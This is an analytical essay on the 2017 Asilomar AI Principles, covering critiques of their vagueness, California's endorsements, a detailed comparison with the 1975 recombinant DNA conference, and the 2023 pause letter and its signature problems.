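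They also disagreed about how likely AI was to pose an existential risk. Weld said he could hardly object to taking precautions, but he was uneasy about what he saw as an implicit premise that the chance was significant. He cared more about powerful machines with poor constraints than about intelligent ones. Knight Capital's trading program lost $440 million in 45 minutes, although it was far less intelligent than DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, which couldn't hurt anyone.

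### Two readings of "capability caution"

The clearest disagreement was over Principle 19, which the institute called "capability caution". The principle is that, because there is no consensus on the subject, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities".

Weld first responded "I agree!" because, as a scientist, he opposed strong assumptions about anything. But the principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that AI might soon become superhuman in general and that people needed to worry about this now. He feared this worry would distract from more likely problems. He was much more concerned about job losses, and about terrorists who might program an AI system to kill people, than about a system that decided to do so itself.

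Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, read the same sentence as a rule for engineers. He told Conn (2017), in *Roman Yampolskiy Interview*, that cryptographers plan for the worst case and that people who work on AI safety should likewise prepare for AI that is "maximally capable". If such AI never arrived, they would have lost nothing by preparing.

Yampolskiy's rule goes well beyond the principle's text. Avoiding the assumption that AI has a low limit doesn't require assuming that it has none, and "maximally capable" is itself a strong assumption. Weld was closer to the literal wording, and he had a point about its slant, since the principle warns against confidence that AI will stay limited but not against confidence that it won't.

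Yampolskiy and Weld mainly disagreed about whether unnecessary preparation for superintelligence would do harm. Yampolskiy thought it wouldn't, so he could recommend preparing for the worst. Weld thought attention was scarce, and that any attention given to superintelligence was taken away from employment and misuse. He still thought it important for some people to work on general AI, and he applauded support for their research. Principle 19 doesn't specify how many people should do this work, so both men could sign it.

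Their expectations differed even more. According to the preamble to the principles, the decades and centuries ahead will bring "amazing opportunities". Yampolskiy doubted that anyone could create beneficial AI in the long run and expected humans to lose all control of superintelligent systems. He signed anyway, to show the world that leaders in the field took these issues seriously.

### The signatures and California's endorsement

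More than 1,500 people had signed the principles by the end of January 2017, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The fullest later breakdown is in a resolution that California legislators introduced in June 2023, reproduced in AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023). It counts 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people. The total of 5,720 matches the institute's current figure, so the list seems not to have grown since.

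The resolution overstates the standing of the 3,923 by calling them "leaders in government, industry, and academia". The Future of Life Institute calls this group "others", and anyone can sign. Nearly all the signers, including researchers, had no part in the vote at Asilomar and accepted a finished text.

California's endorsement dates from five years earlier. Kevin Kiley, a member of the State Assembly, introduced Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 in April 2018. He told the news site Techwire that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed the principles, and that Musk and Hawking had endorsed them. The Assembly passed the resolution on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August, according to Open States' *ACR 215* (2018), and nobody in either house voted against it.

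The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists all the principles and expresses support for them as "guiding values" for AI and related public policy. It creates no duty for any company or state agency, and requires only that the Assembly's chief clerk send copies to the resolution's author. The Future of Life Institute welcomed the vote as historic but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

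The 2023 resolution, ACR 96, was an attempt to repeat the endorsement. The Assembly adopted it 74 to 0 in August, and the Senate sent it to a committee, the last step that Open States' *ACR 96* (2023) records. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, marks it as enacted in November 2024, which looks like an error, since both houses must adopt a concurrent resolution.

A sympathetic reader could interpret the principles loosely. *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of ACR 96, says they were intended to put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, although none of the 23 mentions profits.

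### Are the principles too vague to matter?

Critics complained almost immediately that the principles were vague. In *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI*, Stilgoe and Maynard (2017) called them "good stuff" but "all rather Motherhood and Apple Pie". Andrew Maynard had attended the conference. The technology site Gizmodo added that the list had no provision for enforcement or updates, and that developers could violate it without consequences.

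Blue and Hogan gave examples and referred readers to a longer critique by Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues, the Federation of German Scientists' *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Principle 1 contrasts "undirected" with "beneficial" intelligence, but something undirected can do good and something under control can do harm. Principle 12 gives people rights over the data "they generate", which leaves out data that others collect about them. The second example is more serious, because a company could respect the principle and still build a detailed profile of someone from other people's records. Their complaint about Principle 3, that conflict between researchers and policymakers can be useful, is weaker, because a "constructive and healthy exchange" can include disagreement.

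Some of the principles are much vaguer than others. Under Principle 8, a competent human authority should be able to audit an autonomous system's explanation of its part in a judicial decision. A defence lawyer could find out whether a court's software met that standard. Under Principle 18, an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons simply "should be avoided", and Weld objected that this lacked "any operational form". Each side in such a race can blame the other. IIIM, the Icelandic institute, had a policy on the same subject that was easy to check. The institute would not take on any project with military funding.

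The organisers reply that they never meant to write a code. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) presents the principles as material for "vigorous discussion" and as "aspirational goals". Aguirre told Gizmodo he hoped people would interpret the call for beneficial intelligence in many ways, as long as developers thought about the consequences of their tools. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, called the list "a work in progress" in an interview for *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?* (Conn, 2017).

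This is a reasonable defence of a first draft, and discussion did follow. The institute published interviews with 15 signers, including the critical ones, and Blue and Hogan accept that the principles helped set the agenda for later frameworks. But the discussion didn't change the text. Bengio thought the word "assured" in the value alignment principle was too strong and preferred something like "we'll do our best". Walsh wanted to delete "highly" from "highly autonomous" so that the principle would cover simpler systems too. Hibbard (2017) argued in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that the two principles on transparency were much too narrow. The institute's page still has the wording that California copied in 2018, including "assured" and "highly".

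Lin defended the principles differently, arguing that norms can shape behaviour without any law behind them. His example was the treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which the United States had not signed but, he said in 2017, obeyed anyway for fear of global condemnation. The principles are harder to police than the treaty, because other countries can recognise a landmine but outsiders can rarely tell whether a laboratory has cut corners, especially when nobody has defined what counts as doing so. Lin also had doubts, telling Conn that if norms were the main line of defence, "we're going to be in for a rough ride". He pointed out that doctors and lawyers need a licence and have a professional code, but anyone who can write code can work on AI, so it is hard to say whom a code of ethics would cover.

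Nobody has the authority to hold the laboratories to any of the 23 principles. The Future of Life Institute lists research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI among the endorsers, but they signed as individuals, so Hassabis's signature did not bind Google and Bengio's did not bind the University of Montreal. A critic can still point to the gap between a signature and a company's conduct. The institute did something similar in the 2023 pause letter, where it quoted Principle 20 on planning for advanced AI and complained that the planning wasn't happening. By February 2026 Tegmark was asking for legislation. He said in a statement published by the institute that people's safety and rights must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy".

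## Does the comparison with the 1975 recombinant DNA conference hold?

The biologists' meeting at Asilomar in February 1975 led to rules that laboratories had to follow, while the AI researchers' meeting there in 2017 did not. Admirers and critics of the Asilomar AI Principles both compare the two meetings. The comparison works for the format, since both times invited experts wrote guidance for their own field. It mostly fails for enforcement, because the biologists had a short list of worrying experiments, a public agency that funded most of the research, and a halt that had already begun.

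### From one experiment to a moratorium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have spliced together from different organisms. In spring 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to insert bacterial genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives the fullest account of what followed. Donald Fredrickson was an interested party, because he had directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during the later stages of the controversy.

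Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan that June at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. It included putting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the workshop, telephoned Berg to object that a bacterium carrying tumour genes might infect people. Berg consulted colleagues and in the autumn postponed that part of the experiment. His group made the hybrid molecule in 1972 but didn't put it into bacteria. Berg also arranged a meeting at Asilomar in January 1973 on the hazards of tumour viruses. About 100 scientists reviewed the evidence there and found no proof that any known virus caused cancer in humans.

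Splicing DNA was difficult at first, so few laboratories could have repeated Berg's work. Then Mertz found that the enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA leaving "sticky" ends, which join to any other DNA cut the same way. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, told the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids what the enzyme could do. He and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used it to combine two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Each plasmid made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic.

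Two researchers asked the conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour of discussion, the scientists still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. Singer and Söll wrote the letter, which *Science* published in September.

The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee. At its meeting in April 1974, as Berg recalled, Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University remarked that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. They did so in July. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

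- Type 1 experiments would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins.
- Type 2 experiments would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

They asked only that people carefully weigh plans for a third kind of experiment, which linked animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that waiting would hold up worthwhile science.

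Eleven people signed the letter: Berg, David Baltimore, Boyer, Cohen, Ronald Davis, David Hogness, Daniel Nathans, Richard Roblin, James Watson, Sherman Weissman and Zinder. Watson had shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, and Berg, Baltimore and Nathans won Nobel Prizes within the next six years. Boyer, Cohen, Davis and Hogness had done experiments that the letter cited as examples of the new technique, so they were proposing limits on their own research.

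Nobody had the power to enforce the moratorium, but scientists everywhere observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, responded with a 16-page memorandum promising to stop Type 1 experiments he had already begun.

### The 1975 conference and its rules

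The conference lasted from 24 to 27 February 1975. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants, 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. Baltimore warned them at the start that there was nobody else to turn to if they couldn't reach a consensus.

Participants at the 1975 conference disagreed a good deal. On the second day, Watson called for an end to the moratorium, without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. Singer immediately asked him what had changed in the six months since he had helped start the moratorium. Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared that rules for risks nobody could measure might bring police into the laboratory, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*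 (2015).

The British-based biologist Sydney Brenner helped the conference make progress by promoting "biological containment", which meant weakening the bacteria, or the viruses and plasmids that carried genes into them, so that they couldn't survive outside a laboratory. One group worked late that night and by morning had designed a safer virus on paper.

On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists what might happen to them if somebody was harmed. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, suggested that the Secretary of Labor might have the final say over their research. The prospect made the scientists more determined to agree on something themselves, and the organisers spent the night writing a provisional statement.

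Berg hoped to avoid formal votes the next morning, but the participants soon insisted on them. They agreed overwhelmingly that work should resume with safeguards. In the final vote on the whole statement, four or five people raised their hands against it. Fredrickson identifies the opponents as Watson, Lederberg, Cohen, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky. Cohen protested that he couldn't support a text without seeing its wording.

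Watson, Cohen and Boyer had all signed the 1974 letter, which committed them to a temporary halt, but they objected to what other people later based on it. Boyer later called the conference a "nightmare".

The organisers redrafted the statement after the conference. In the published version, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, said that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Principle 21 of the Asilomar AI Principles has much the same idea. But the biologists went on to describe four levels of precaution:

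- For minimal risk, scientists should wear laboratory coats and not eat, drink or smoke at work.
- For low risk, they should also stop sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, which was then common.
- For moderate risk, they should add gloves, weakened bacteria and rooms with low air pressure, so that air flows in and not out.
- For high risk, they should work behind air locks, shower on leaving and treat all waste.

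Participants at the 1975 conference also named experiments that nobody should do yet, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. A visitor could have seen whether a laboratory was following most of these rules.

The day after the conference ended, an NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. It first relaxed them substantially at the end of 1978, after scientists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous.

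### Was the echo deliberate?

The organisers of the AAAI panel's 2009 meeting at Asilomar deliberately echoed the 1975 conference. Horvitz and Selman shared the biologists' aim of social responsibility and wanted a report as crisp and digestible as theirs. However, they warned that "the symbolism stops there", because the biologists had faced an urgent problem during a moratorium and AI had no such emergency. In his 2015 slides, Selman described the 2009 meeting as "modeled after" the one in 1975 and left out the warning.

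The evidence for 2017 is weaker. The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* calls the choice of Asilomar "no coincidence", but that is an outsider's judgement. It's probably right, since at least seven of the guests had belonged to the 2009 panel and Asilomar was famous for the 1975 conference. The Future of Life Institute described the 2017 meeting's purpose as finding out the AI community's shared vision, "should it exist". That was much less specific than Berg's task of deciding whether certain experiments could restart and under what conditions.

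### Grace's comparison with AI safety

The most careful comparison is Katja Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), written between the two AI documents. Grace asked whether the 1975 meeting was a useful precedent for work on AI risk. She interviewed Berg and Baltimore and wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had an obvious interest in the answer. She chose six features that might make AI safety work look unpromising and checked whether the biologists had faced them too.

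| Feature | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | AI risk as of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | New organisms, but similar to known germs and invasive species | Greater, with scenarios such as government by non-humans |
| Concern among scientists | Many leading biologists worried, and some led the response | Experts more divided, and AI researchers seldom in the lead |
| Complexity of the prediction | Speculative, and dependent on several disciplines | Also speculative |
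| Specificity of the solution | Mostly useless if the danger was unreal, apart from better laboratory safety | Mixed: some basic research would be useful anyway |
| Chances to learn from mistakes | Few, because a released germ might be impossible to recall | Few, for similar reasons |
| Time before the danger | Almost none, since the experiments were ready to begin | Fifteen years or more |

Grace thought the biggest difference was timing. She found no sign that anyone at Asilomar had prepared for a danger more than fifteen years away. Baltimore told her that the participants were fully occupied with experiments that were already possible. The 1975 conference therefore can't show that scientists will act decades in advance, as the 2015 letter and the longer-term AI principles called for. It is a better precedent for the pause letter, whose signers were worried about models that companies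 might train within months.

Grace also wrote in July 2015 that "AI researchers are rarely the people leading action on AI risk". Many senior researchers had signed a letter six months earlier, but a physicist's nonprofit had organised it. Russell was an important exception to Grace's claim. By 2023 the claim was out of date, since Bengio was publicly arguing for a pause.

Grace's other main finding is that the feared germs never appeared and almost certainly never would have, which makes 1975 harder to cite as a success. The biologists may still have been right to be careful, since a small chance of disaster can justify precautions. But their precautions were never really tested, and Grace found that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers had thought.

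She also gave an example of why partial precautions may not be enough. Suppose dangerous germs escape about once a month, and new safety rules halve the rate. If the germs cause a brief stomach ache, the rules prevent half the harm. But if a single escape would destroy civilisation, the rules only extend the average wait for disaster from one month to two. The 1975 rules mostly reduced the chance of an escape, which is a good approach to harms people can survive. If AI poses an existential risk, similar rules would need to make failure extremely unlikely.

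When MIRI announced the report, it noted that nobody had separately vetted the conclusions. The report contains some minor errors that don't affect the comparison. For example, Grace calls Cohen a Nobel laureate, probably because another biochemist named Stanley Cohen won the prize.

### How specific was the danger?

In 1974 a biologist could read the letter and work out whether a planned experiment was on the list of those to avoid. The signers didn't know how likely harm was, but they described how it might happen: *E. coli* lives in people and exchanges DNA with other bacteria, some of which cause disease.

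The professors who signed the 2015 letter had no list of dangerous experiments like the one biologists drew up in 1974. Most of the risks discussed at Asilomar in 2017 concerned systems that nobody could yet build, and nobody could say which experiment or line of code would be dangerous. The pause letter was closer to the 1974 approach because it singled out work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, although it identified a class of product rather than a mechanism of harm.

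The biologists understood their laboratory risks rather poorly, so the difference in knowledge is smaller than Blue and Hogan suggest when they contrast them with AI experts who speculated about doomsday. Many of the biologists had little training in handling dangerous germs. When Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on epidemics, asked members of one working group to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, they sheepishly admitted that they had too little. The best way to find out whether an experiment was dangerous was also to do it, which is true of some AI research.

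The biologists had a practical way to limit the damage while they learned. They could put an experiment behind an air lock or use a bacterium that was likely to die outside the laboratory. AI researchers in 2017 had proposals for controlling a highly capable system, but these were research problems, not equipment they could install.

### Who could enforce the rules?

The NIH paid for most of the relevant research in the United States, so a scientist who ignored its guidelines risked losing a grant. Grace thought this was plausibly quite important. No one had similar power over AI. The Future of Life Institute gave grants, but a company that trained large models with its own money did not need one. California's legislators could have passed a binding law, but they passed a resolution that imposed no duties.

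Money can't be the whole explanation, though, because biologists also observed the 1974 moratorium, which no funder enforced. The field was small, its leading members knew one another, and many of them expected the halt to be short. The British astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspected that a voluntary agreement would be harder to reach today because fields are larger and competition is more intense.

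Companies also followed the NIH guidelines, although they weren't required to. Baltimore told Grace that everyone in the industry obeyed every recommendation. Companies had reason to fear lawsuits and bad publicity, and they could afford better facilities than universities. This is the most hopeful part of the precedent for AI, since it suggests that private firms will sometimes accept voluntary rules. But the biotechnology companies could continue their research while complying, whereas an AI company that stops training its best model gives its competitors a chance to overtake it.

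### Public science and private companies

All five organisers of the 1975 conference worked for universities or public research bodies. The participant list includes at least five people from companies or their research institutes, including Merck, Roche and General Electric, but they were a small minority. The guests at the 2017 meeting included the heads of companies that were competing to build advanced AI.

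Berg thought this difference mattered. Blue and Hogan quote a 2008 article in which he advised publicly funded scientists to work with the public on regulation as early as possible. He wrote that once company scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late". By that standard it was already rather late for AI in 2017, and later still in 2023, when Quartz noted that OpenAI was withholding details of how it had trained GPT-4, partly because of competition. Such secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a company is following a rule.

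The biologists of 1975 also had some commercial interests. Cohen and Boyer's work led to the first biotechnology patent, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. According to Berg, the prospect of commercial products later helped persuade people not to ban the research. The biologists may have been luckiest in their timing, because they agreed on their rules just before large sums were at stake.

### Signers with something to lose

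The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky wrote that the names on the 1974 letter read like "a Who's Who in molecular biology". The early signers of the 2015 letter were about as eminent in AI. But the biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain work and stopped it themselves, while the AI professors of 2015 asked for more research, and several of them then received grants to do it. The 2023 signers did ask for a halt, but few professors could have afforded to train a model larger than GPT-4.

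People are more convincing when they argue against their own interests. A biologist who gave up a promising experiment gave colleagues good reason to think the worry was sincere. A professor who asked a company to give up its next model might be just as sincere, but sacrificed much less by asking.

Berg's committee of biologists also wrote on behalf of an official body, the National Research Council, which is part of the National Academy of Sciences, while the four AI documents came from campaigning nonprofits.

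### Moratorium first, or conference first?

The biologists stopped some experiments in July 1974, seven months before their conference, whereas the Future of Life Institute called for a pause more than six years after the AI researchers met in January 2017.

This order affected what the participants agreed on. In 1975 they had experiments waiting, and on the last morning Berg had until noon to get a vote. If the conference had failed, they would have had to keep waiting, or break the moratorium and perhaps provoke Congress. They therefore had a strong reason to accept specific rules, even ones they disliked.

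Nobody at the 2017 conference was waiting for permission to resume work. If the guests had failed to agree on a principle, the organisers could have left it out, and everyone would have continued the same research. The 90 per cent rule encouraged mild wording, and the guests faced no deadline or loss that would have pushed them towards stronger wording.

The AI organisers' surveys gave their guests more control over the text than participants had in 1975. Berg's committee took a show of hands on a statement that participants had first seen that morning, then rewrote it.

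### Do experts decide too much?

Some scholars think the 1975 conference was a bad model even for biology. The historian of science Benjamin Hurlbut has argued that the model gets democracy wrong. In his account, scientists decide which dangers count, discuss the ones they can manage, and then tell everyone else their conclusions. The public can react only to a problem the experts have already defined. In *Taking responsibility*, an essay for *Science*, Hurlbut (2025) accepts that such self-regulation can protect scientists' independence for a while, but he thinks it has ultimately produced "reactive distrust".

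The 1975 conference provides good evidence for this criticism. Baltimore announced at the opening that biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans were off the agenda. Many people outside the field cared more about these subjects than about laboratory safety. On the third morning, participants received an open letter from the group Science for the People. Its writers, who included molecular biologists, doubted that their profession was "capable of wisely regulating this development alone" and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference didn't formally discuss the letter.

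Blue and Hogan connect Hurlbut's view with later events. In the 1990s, scientists' assurances that genetically modified food was safe did not satisfy people who objected to it on commercial or ethical grounds. Participants at a meeting in 2000 to mark the conference's 25th anniversary concluded that the original format no longer suited such disputes. Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology at Harvard, later proposed a global observatory for gene editing to bring a much wider range of views into decisions about the technology.

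Blue and Hogan argue that the Future of Life Institute repeated the faults of the 1975 conference and added new ones. They are right that the institute chose who attended and that the public had no part in writing the principles. Their claim that the AI conference focused on existential risk and neglected present harms is less convincing. Only five of the 23 principles deal with longer-term issues, while others concern privacy, courts, weapons and the sharing of wealth.

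Hurlbut criticises the biologists for keeping to a narrow technical question, but the AI researchers took up broad social ones, such as how a country should share its wealth. This doesn't answer the democratic objection and may even strengthen it, since computer scientists have no special authority on such questions, while molecular biologists could at least claim some special knowledge of DNA.

Several of Blue and Hogan's factual claims are also wrong or misleading, in addition to their figure of over 1,000 attendees:

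- They write that Berg's group proposed in 1972 to put SV40 genes into a virus that infects bacteria. The group planned in 1971 to put other genes into SV40, as the title of the scientific paper that Blue and Hogan cite makes clear.
- They present the January 1973 meeting as a response to scientific and public concern about recombinant DNA. It dealt with tumour viruses, its published proceedings don't mention recombinant DNA experiments, and the controversy had not yet reached the public.
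- They describe the 1974 moratorium as a halt to recombinant DNA research. The signers asked people to defer only two types of experiment.
- They put the call for an AI pause five years after the principles. The gap was over six years.
- They credit Bostrom with the concept of effective altruism and define it as a belief in creating wealth. Other philosophers, chiefly Toby Ord and William MacAskill, launched the movement, and its aim is to do good, not to create wealth.
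- They say that the people and institutions behind the AI conference all had financial interests in AI development. Some did, but the Future of Life Institute's founders include a physicist and a cosmologist, and the institute takes no money from AI companies.

Most of these mistakes are about background and don't affect the argument. The last one matters more because Blue and Hogan use it to explain why the principles are so friendly to industry. A simpler explanation is that the organisers wanted company leaders, among others, to agree to them.

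### The defence of the 1975 format

Berg and Baltimore replied that the conference succeeded because it was narrow. They told Grace that the participants could agree because they discussed scientific questions, and that the same format would not suit a dispute about values, such as the one over stem cells. Berg also said that they had no control over germ warfare. If the group had also tried to settle the ethics of human genetic engineering in those three and a half days, it probably would not have agreed on safety measures such as air locks.

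Berg thought the press was important too. With so many reporters present, nobody could dismiss the conference as "a secretive meeting of scientists". The organisers let the reporters hear the arguments but made them wait until the end to publish. The organisers of the 2015 AI conference in Puerto Rico, by contrast, kept journalists out.

Another advantage was that the NIH could loosen its guidelines as evidence of safety came in, which is often harder with a law. Berg believed that scientists' openness also won them trust, although the trust had limits. According to Fredrickson, people fought over the research in Congress, the courts and town meetings for about five years. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned some of the research for a time and then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. Distillations magazine reports that in 1977 Berg said of the moratorium,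 "In that time and place it was the right thing to do," but that he didn't know what he would say if he had to decide again.

The defence is reasonable for recombinant DNA, but it offers little support for the Asilomar AI Principles. Berg recommended his format for technical questions, in fields that public scientists still led. The AI principles are largely about values, and private companies already had a leading role in AI.

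### The fiftieth anniversary

In February 2025, scientists, historians and others met at Asilomar to reconsider the 1975 conference. More than 300 people attended, according to a participant writing for ISAAA AfriCenter, about twice as many as in 1975. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* lists among the topics AI, the use of engineered organisms outside containment, and biological weapons, which David Baltimore had excluded from discussion in 1975.

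Opinions of the original meeting remained mixed. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who had spoken in 1975, told Michigan Public (2025) that the participants had been "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work". The zoologist and historian Matthew Cobb was more generous, writing in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) that anyone who uses insulin should be grateful for genetic engineering and for Asilomar, since engineered microbes now make the drug. Patients clearly benefit from genetic engineering, but whether they also benefited from the conference depends on what would have happened without it. Congress might have imposed stricter rules or none at all.

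The organisers invited a broader group, including 50 "Next Generation Leaders", to try to answer the old complaint about a closed meeting. One of these leaders was Kosmehl, from the campaign group Save Our Seeds, who attended on a grant (Kosmehl, 2025). GMWatch, the website that published Kosmehl's account, still introduced the conference as an "exclusive event".

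## What did the 2023 pause letter ask for, and why did academics sign it?

The 2023 pause letter called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. The 2015 letter and the Asilomar AI Principles had not asked others to stop work. The pause letter, which the Future of Life Institute still hosts, said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors. It also said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs couldn't arrange a pause quickly.

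The letter asked laboratories and independent experts to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Systems that followed the protocols had to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard borrowed from criminal law. In a footnote, the institute claims "ample legal precedent" for this, citing the OECD's AI principles, which say only that systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". That is a lower standard. Most people think the risk of driving is reasonable, though nobody could prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a car is safe.

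The signers didn't say what would end the pause. Six months was a minimum, so a literal reader could conclude that the pause should last until someone had written protocols that met the standard, which might take decades. The Future of Life Institute had a shorter pause in mind. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes a "central hope" that companies would stop racing for long enough to coordinate.

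The signers also wanted AI developers to work with policymakers on reforms, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic content, certification of AI systems, legal liability for harm and public funding for safety research. The institute acknowledged that these reforms would take longer than six months, and published more detailed policy recommendations on 12 April.

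OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit the growth of their computing power. The signers agreed and wrote that "that point is now."

### What counted as "more powerful than GPT-4"?

The letter does not define power. The institute later suggested that a pause could apply to any training run above a certain amount of computation, since most researchers consider computation a good proxy for power. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of words or word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion values on a trillion fragments would take about 6 × 10²³ operations.

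To set the limit at GPT-4's level, however, regulators would have needed to know how much computation was used to train it. OpenAI had withheld that figure, as the Future of Life Institute pointed out in its newsletter. Computation is also only a proxy for how powerful a model is. If engineers found a training method that was twice as efficient, they could build a more powerful model without exceeding the limit, and a ban on large training runs would give them a reason to look for one.

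The signers also did not explain how anyone could verify a halt, as WIRED noted in *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023).

A limit at GPT-4's level would have affected OpenAI, the leading company, first. A rival with a weaker model could have kept training until it caught up, while OpenAI waited. The institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, but the pause would have erased OpenAI's lead over any rival that was four months behind.

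Some people suspected that the letter was aimed at OpenAI, because Elon Musk had signed it and was a critic of the company. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, called the idea "quite hilarious". He told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter and that it was "not about one company" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). But the version that WIRED quoted did single out an OpenAI product, asking for a halt to "the currently-being-trained GPT-5". An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company was not training GPT-5. The final letter omits the phrase, and WIRED added a note that an earlier draft had contained an error, presumably this one.

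### What the signers left alone

The signers wanted researchers to concentrate on making existing systems more accurate, easier to interpret and more trustworthy. They did not want to stop AI development in general, and companies could have gone on selling GPT-4, building products with it and training smaller models. The institute wrote that its request concerned "a very small pool of actors".

Some people who liked the idea of a pause thought the letter's version too narrow. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and former White House adviser, wanted a pause that covered systems already in use and included a plan for what came next. He told Hendrix (2023), in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, that he didn't see the letter "doing any of this". He was right that the letter didn't cover systems already in use. His other complaint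 is a little harsh, because the letter's list of reforms is a rough plan, though it has no timetable and puts nobody in charge.

### How the institute gathered names

The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other AI experts, as well as the heads of several nonprofits that work on AI. The other signers learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign. They could only accept the text as written or refuse to sign, whereas the guests at Asilomar in 2017 could suggest changes and vote on each principle.

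According to Struckman and Kupiec, the institute personally approached leading researchers and people in industry in the weeks before publication, and hundreds of them signed. It then opened a web form to everyone. Daily Nous counted over 1,100 names by the night of Tuesday 28 March in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). They included the philosophers Seth Lazar of the Australian National University, James Maclaurin of Otago and Huw Price of Cambridge. Kahn (2023) also found the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. In *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, Perrigo (2023) reported that the list had at least four Google employees, three of them from DeepMind, and nobody from OpenAI.

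### False names and withdrawals

The institute had given journalists the letter under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. Someone shared it early on social media, and people began adding false names before the institute was ready.

The names at the top of the list included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates. Altman's name was especially surprising, since he would have been asking his own company to stop. Gorrell described the episode in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*. Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its checks. After the embargo ended, Altman's name reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule seemed to have signed too.

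People also impersonated China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, according to VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. The fake LeCun signature was probably the most misleading for anyone interested in expert opinion, because he had signed the 2015 letter and his name looked plausible. On 29 March, Hendrix still found an entry for the film character John Wick, listed as a massage therapist.

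The institute then stopped adding names to the public list but kept collecting them. It posted a notice that its checks needed to catch up and that it had directly verified the names near the top. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell privately that some of the names shocked them and that they "didn't trust any of it".

This distrust was excessive for the best-known signers. A Reuters reporter confirmed that Musk and Mostaque had signed, Mila announced Bengio's signature, and several professors told journalists why they had signed. The names further down the list are harder to trust. The Future of Life Institute now describes its checks on open letters as an email confirmation, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review. It marks a signature as "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the person or can link to their public declaration. Confirming an email address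 doesn't prove that a signer is a professor.

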